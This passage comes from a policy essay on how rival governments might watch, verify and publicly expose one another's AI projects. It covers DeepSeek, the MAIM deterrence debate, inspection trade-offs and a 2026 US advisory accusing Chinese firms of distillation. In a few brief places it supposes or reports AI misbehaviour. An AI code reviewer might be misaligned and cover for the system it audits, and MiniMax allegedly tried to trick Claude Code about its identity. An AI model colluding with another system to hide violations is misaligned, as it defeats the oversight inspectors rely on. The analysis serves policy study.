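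Either a false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and set off an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new kind of model design and let China gain a decisive lead. Uncertainty could also push each side to strike early, because each would know that the other was worried.

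### The DeepSeek surprise

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. It rivalled leading American models, although the company had spent considerably less and used much less computing infrastructure. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. The release shocked financial markets. Arnold quotes the Cipher Brief, a security publication, which reported that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as were many leading AI developers. The publication inferred that the intelligence agencies had not given proper warning.

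DeepSeek was a known company, but American officials had not recognized how much progress its methods had allowed it to make. Satellites could not have helped, because the surprise was how little hardware DeepSeek had needed.

Research of this kind can leave very few traces. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. It found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is less than one ordinary AI server. He also points out that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. A team that wants to advance the state of the art therefore has to run larger experiments eventually, which are easier to detect.

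The episode is an imperfect test of whether rivals can watch each other. The agencies may have written warnings that remain secret or that officials did not read, as happened with reports before India's 1974 nuclear test. They also had less reason to follow a Chinese start-up before it became famous. Finally, the surprise was about R1's capability. Recognising that a project is reckless or that its model is misaligned should be harder, because a company has every reason to show off a capable model.

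### The reply to Arnold

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They argue that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. In their view, states will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, and clear warnings, agreed steps of escalation and shared inspections would make a bad situation more stable.

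They are also more optimistic about what rivals can see. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware in buildings that are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and most companies guard their information badly. They propose watching above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design better AI without people. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections, which would leave time to act.

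Their first point is fair. Arnold doesn't offer a safer kind of race, and he wants to repair MAIM by having states track more signs of progress. But if poor visibility is a general problem, it still weakens deterrence, because a threat to sabotage dangerous projects won't restrain a government that expects its own project to go unnoticed.

The recursion threshold would also be hard to observe. AI companies are already automating more of their research, but people still play an important part in it. From outside, a company whose AI does 95 percent of the research may look the same as one whose AI does all of it. An insider could tell the difference, at least until the company had few human researchers left.

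Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a state responded to pressure by hardening its data centres and refusing all transparency, others would have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. In Iraq, however, Saddam Hussein's evasions convinced intelligence services around the world that he had weapons he did not have. A government might also protect its data centres simply because a rival had threatened to attack them.

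Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. But the bombing in Iran left inspectors unable to monitor the country's most highly enriched uranium. Sabotage may delay a project and also leave rivals knowing less about what remains of it.

### Checking limits on research

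Governments could learn much more if they agreed to let each other inspect their AI projects. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 possible ways to check whether countries are obeying a ban on certain AI research. He doesn't say which research a ban should cover.

| Purpose | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
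| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, advance registration of research |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs, watching what AI models are working on |
| Stopping dangerous tools from spreading | 3 | Protecting algorithms and research-capable models |

Scher expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence to work best for detecting secret projects. Both are available now, while many of the methods for checking chips still need a lot of development. Without an agreement, a rival could use only a few of the listed methods, mainly spying and offers to protect defectors. It could not station auditors in a foreign laboratory or demand to read the laboratory's code.

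One method is to test models for unexplained improvement. If a treaty had frozen AI progress but a country's models kept improving, someone would probably be breaking the rules. This method builds on testing that CAISI already does, but it requires access to the models, so it would fail against an entirely secret project. Researchers also can't predict precisely how much a given amount of computing should improve a model, so a surprising score would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove cheating.

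Scher thinks the hardest problem is a secret data centre, especially once AI can do research by itself. Until then, a hidden project also needs skilled researchers, one of whom may talk, whereas an automated project needs mainly chips. He is unsure how easy verification would be, and notes that verification tools could also help a government suppress legitimate research or spy on its critics.

### Access that reveals too much

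An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also see enough to threaten that state. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. They examine this problem in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, great-power competition in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War.

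In a simplified form, let *x* be the amount of access that inspectors have. More access raises the other side's confidence that the state is complying, *c*(*x*), and also raises the harm that the inspected state could suffer from what the inspectors learn, *h*(*x*). The two can agree only if some level of access satisfies both

*c*(*x*) ≥ the least confidence the other side will accept, and
*h*(*x*) ≤ the most harm the inspected state will tolerate.

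Some weapons can be monitored without exposing how they are made. A satellite, for example, can count missile silos without revealing how to build the missile. This seems harder with AI, at least when judging whether a project is safe. To understand a training run, an inspector may need to read the code, which contains the methods that give a company its lead. Scher observes that these secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which an inspector could remember. Thorough testing of a model works best with access to its weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

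The problem is milder between allies. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 together and compared it with American models whose usual filters were off. An American company would be very unlikely to give a Chinese agency the same access, and the US government would be very unlikely to allow it. Pfizer resisted Russian inspectors in the 1990s even though no military secret was at stake.

Scher proposes an AI reviewer that would read all of a developer's code and tell inspectors only whether the code breaks the rules. Both governments would have to trust the reviewer's judgement and be sure that the developer showed it the real code every time, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not itself misaligned and covering for the system it was checking.

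## Whether a rival would publish what it found

A government that learns that a foreign AI project is dangerous still has to decide whether to tell anyone. A recent American accusation, though about copying and competition rather than safety, helps show how one AI power exposes another and how others react. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American computer networks, publicly accused six Chinese companies of training their AI models on the answers of American models.

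### The accusation of September 2026

Developers call this kind of copying distillation. It involves sending questions to a strong model and training a cheaper one on the answers. The practice is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their strategy. The companies allegedly used a grey market of go-betweens, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another. The agencies also said that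 MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies described the harm as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". In their summary, they did not accuse any of the six of building something dangerous.

The advisory was specific, but outsiders could check little of it. The two longest entries, on DeepSeek and Moonshot, list the American models and skills that each company supposedly copied, but include no account records or request logs. Some details look careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The Moonshot list includes a model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

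The American companies had published better evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that technical data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also reported over 13 million exchanges with MiniMax, at times that fitted that company's product plans. But Anthropic holds the underlying data and competes with the companies it accused.

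Chinese researchers had published the evidence that was easiest to check. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers described a similar method the next year. These papers establish that people in China distilled American models, but not that the six companies ran large covert campaigns.

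Washington risked little by publishing. The requests had passed through American companies' computers, so the agencies had no spy in Beijing to protect. Publishing a report from someone inside a Chinese laboratory would be much harder.

### How China and others answered

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the charge had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It called distillation a normal practice and accused the United States of double standards, saying American companies distil Chinese models too. It had made the same counter-charge in July, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but also offered to discuss AI risks.

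DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry also rejected the charge but did not address the allegations against individual companies.

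Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had made an earlier version of the charge in July, when he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public only two weeks before K3: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." The timing is a good argument against the claim that K3 came mainly from Fable. But a developer can add another model's answers late in training, so the dates don't rule out some copying.

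Independent experts disagreed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese distillation (Toner (2026)). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen (2026)) quotes specialists who called the July accusation "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Both views can be right, since Chinese companies may have copied American models without stealing anything in the legal sense. A US official told Reuters that copying was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

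Some commentators looked at the U.S. government's motives for making the accusation. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggested that coming talks with China explained the timing. The Next Web noted that Chinese models had been undercutting American ones on price, so attributing the low prices to theft also helped American companies. American developers themselves face lawsuits over training data they did not license.

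The accusation had little visible effect on the practice. American officials had already complained privately in July at a meeting in Chengdu, where Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete promises. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Reuters reported in November that the practice had spread into mainstream Chinese industry, though many of the documents it reviewed were older than the advisory. Washington announced tighter limits on chip sales to China that month, but Reuters did not link them to the advisory.

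### The choices open to a government

If a government discovers a project abroad that really is reckless, it has at least five options, and publishing what it found is only one of them.

A rival may want to copy a project instead of exposing it, as the Soviet Union did with the American atomic bomb. If the rival copies a misaligned AI model, two countries will have that model.

The government could speed up its own project for fear of coming second. It could do this without making evidence public or reaching an agreement with anyone, and it would please the people who already wanted more money for AI. But rushing would leave less time for safety tests, so discovering one reckless project could lead to another. Getting ahead might protect a country from domination by its rival, but not from a system that the rival has lost control of.

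Sabotage doesn't depend on persuading anyone either, and because it depends on surprise, a government that plans it has a reason to keep its evidence secret. The target may retaliate, or rebuild somewhere harder to see, as Iraq did after Israel bombed Osirak. In the September advisory, the agencies recommended a mild form of sabotage, advising American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the answers would be less useful for training.

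A private warning may work better for AI than it did for weapons. Soviet officials knew what Biopreparat was making and wanted to continue, whereas the managers of an AI company presumably don't want a system that disobeys them. If they have overlooked a flaw, a precise description from a foreign government would be useful to them, though they may suspect a trick to slow them down. The warning is less likely to help if they already know about the danger and have accepted it. It could also show them where their security has failed.

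A government that publishes what it found can enlist its allies, the rival's customers and perhaps worried employees at the project itself. But it may lose a source, provoke countermeasures and face demands to open its own laboratories. With AI, an account detailed enough to convince experts might also show them how to build the same system.

Governments can combine these options. Between July and September 2026, the US government complained privately to the Chinese government, publicly accused Chinese companies, and proposed a new way for the two governments to warn each other.

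### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, and kept the dispute over chip exports out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Trump and Xi agreed to the system at the White House later that month. But Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as part of a wider dialogue on what the administration calls "superintelligence".

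Bessent described the channel as a way for each country to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. To do that, a government would have to learn of an accident from its companies and then admit it. Confronting a rival with what spies have found is different, though officials could presumably use the same contacts for both.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. ChinaTechNews.com reported that Bessent had said the November meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the wider dialogue. It is unclear whether either government has used the channel since.

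A private channel lets a government raise a suspicion before it is sure, without humiliating anyone. But if the other side ignores the warning, the public won't know. Computer security researchers often partly solve this problem by telling a software company about a flaw in private and setting a date, commonly 90 days later, when they will publish it. A government could do the same, although 90 days might be too long for a fast-moving AI project, and a deadline could look like a threat.

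### When publishing pays

A simple calculation can compare publishing with a private warning. Let *D* be the harm that the discovering country would suffer in a catastrophe. Let *p* be the amount by which publishing lowers the chance of one, and *q* the amount by which a private warning does. Publishing also brings some benefit *b* from embarrassing a competitor, and some extra cost *C* in lost sources and retaliation. The government does better by publishing if

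(*p* − *q*) × *D* + *b* > *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *D* is 1,000, *p* is 0.05, *q* is 0.03, *b* is 5 and *C* is 40. The left side is 25, which is less than *C*, so the government should warn its rival privately. If other countries could check the evidence and their pressure raised *p* to 0.08, the left side would be 55, and the government should publish.

Publishing therefore makes most sense when the danger crosses borders, because other countries then have their own reason to press for a halt. It also helps if they can check the evidence themselves and if the accuser isn't doing the same thing. The distillation accusation was weak on all three counts. The harm fell mainly on American companies while buyers elsewhere got cheaper models, much of the evidence was private, and China could answer that Americans did it too.

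The warnings about Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer to meeting these conditions. Criminals anywhere could use the model to attack computers anywhere. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic complained that it lacked meaningful safeguards, and other testers could repeat their work after Z.ai released the weights. Anthropic had restricted access to its own model with similar abilities, which weakened the charge of double standards, but the company still had a commercial interest in the matter.

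Even so, some people thought the alarm was overdone. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, a writer on open AI models, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released. He thought this weakened the case for banning such models. The lack of public attributions is limited evidence, because attackers seldom announce which tools they used. In any case, Z.ai could not have recalled the downloaded copies, so a warning would have done more good before the release.

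The benefit *b* is a problem because it doesn't depend on whether the charge is true. If embarrassing a rival helps a government more than publishing hurts it, the government gains from accusing the rival even when the project is harmless.

### Rivals as critics

Rivals look for faults that a sole developer might prefer to ignore. American officials tested Chinese models and published their weaknesses, and researchers in Shanghai did the same with an American model. If only one country had a frontier project, few others might have the money and skill to examine its models closely. A worried insider can also turn to a rival state. Pasechnik could walk into a British embassy because Britain wanted to know what the Soviet Union was doing and could protect him.

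Rivals have more reason to look for some faults than for others. An American agency gains by showing that a Chinese model is easier to hijack than American ones. It gains much less by exposing a flaw that American models share, since readers would ask why American companies were still building models with the same flaw. Companies in both countries use similar training methods, so misalignment could easily be a shared flaw. In that case, each government might prefer to complain about copying, censorship or weak safeguards.

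Audiences know that rivals have a motive to exaggerate, and they discount the charges accordingly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one foreign project in ten is dangerous. A rival accuses 60 percent of the dangerous ones, but also 30 percent of the harmless ones. After an accusation, the chance that the project is dangerous is only

0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 18 percent.

If a neutral tester found no more of the dangerous projects but accused only 5 percent of the harmless ones, the chance that an accused project was dangerous would rise to about 57 percent. After the false claims about Iraq, people outside the United States have some reason to think American accusations are closer to the first case. They have little reason to trust Beijing more, given its blanket denials about distillation.

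Competition may still expose an exaggeration if the accused country can publish a detailed rebuttal that others can test. That is possible for a released model. If the model is secret, the accused government would have to reveal the project to rebut the claim, which it is unlikely to do.

### Independent bodies, journalists and insiders

A neutral institute could make a rival's warning easier to believe by following up private tips with its own tests, as the IAEA does with inspections. It would have less to gain from a false charge than the accuser would. But it would need access to the model, and no treaty gives AI inspectors the rights the IAEA has. Existing regulators are also short of staff. The Next Web reported that the European Union's AI Office has enforcement powers but a very small team, and that no European regulator had said whether the distillation charge should affect companies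 using the Chinese models.

Journalists have already contributed evidence to the distillation dispute. The Reuters review drew on documents written by Chinese researchers and companies, which are harder to dismiss than an American agency's summary. Reuters also revealed the private talks in Chengdu, where Washington tried quiet diplomacy and got no firm commitment. This kind of reporting works less well on secret projects, whose staff don't publish papers about them.

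Employees can explain what documents leave out. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters anonymously that distillation appealed to developers short of computing power because an answer that took a lot of it to produce could be reused many times. Someone inside a reckless project could likewise describe a skipped test or an ignored warning, much earlier than a foreign service would probably hear of it.

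Few employees will come forward if their only alternative to silence is helping a foreign intelligence service. A law could let them take safety evidence to a regulator or an approved outside tester without losing their jobs. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed suggests that the law would have to specify what staff may share and with whom. Investigators would still need to check each claim, since employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge. An American law would not protect a researcher in China, who would need either Beijing's permission to speak or a way out of the country.
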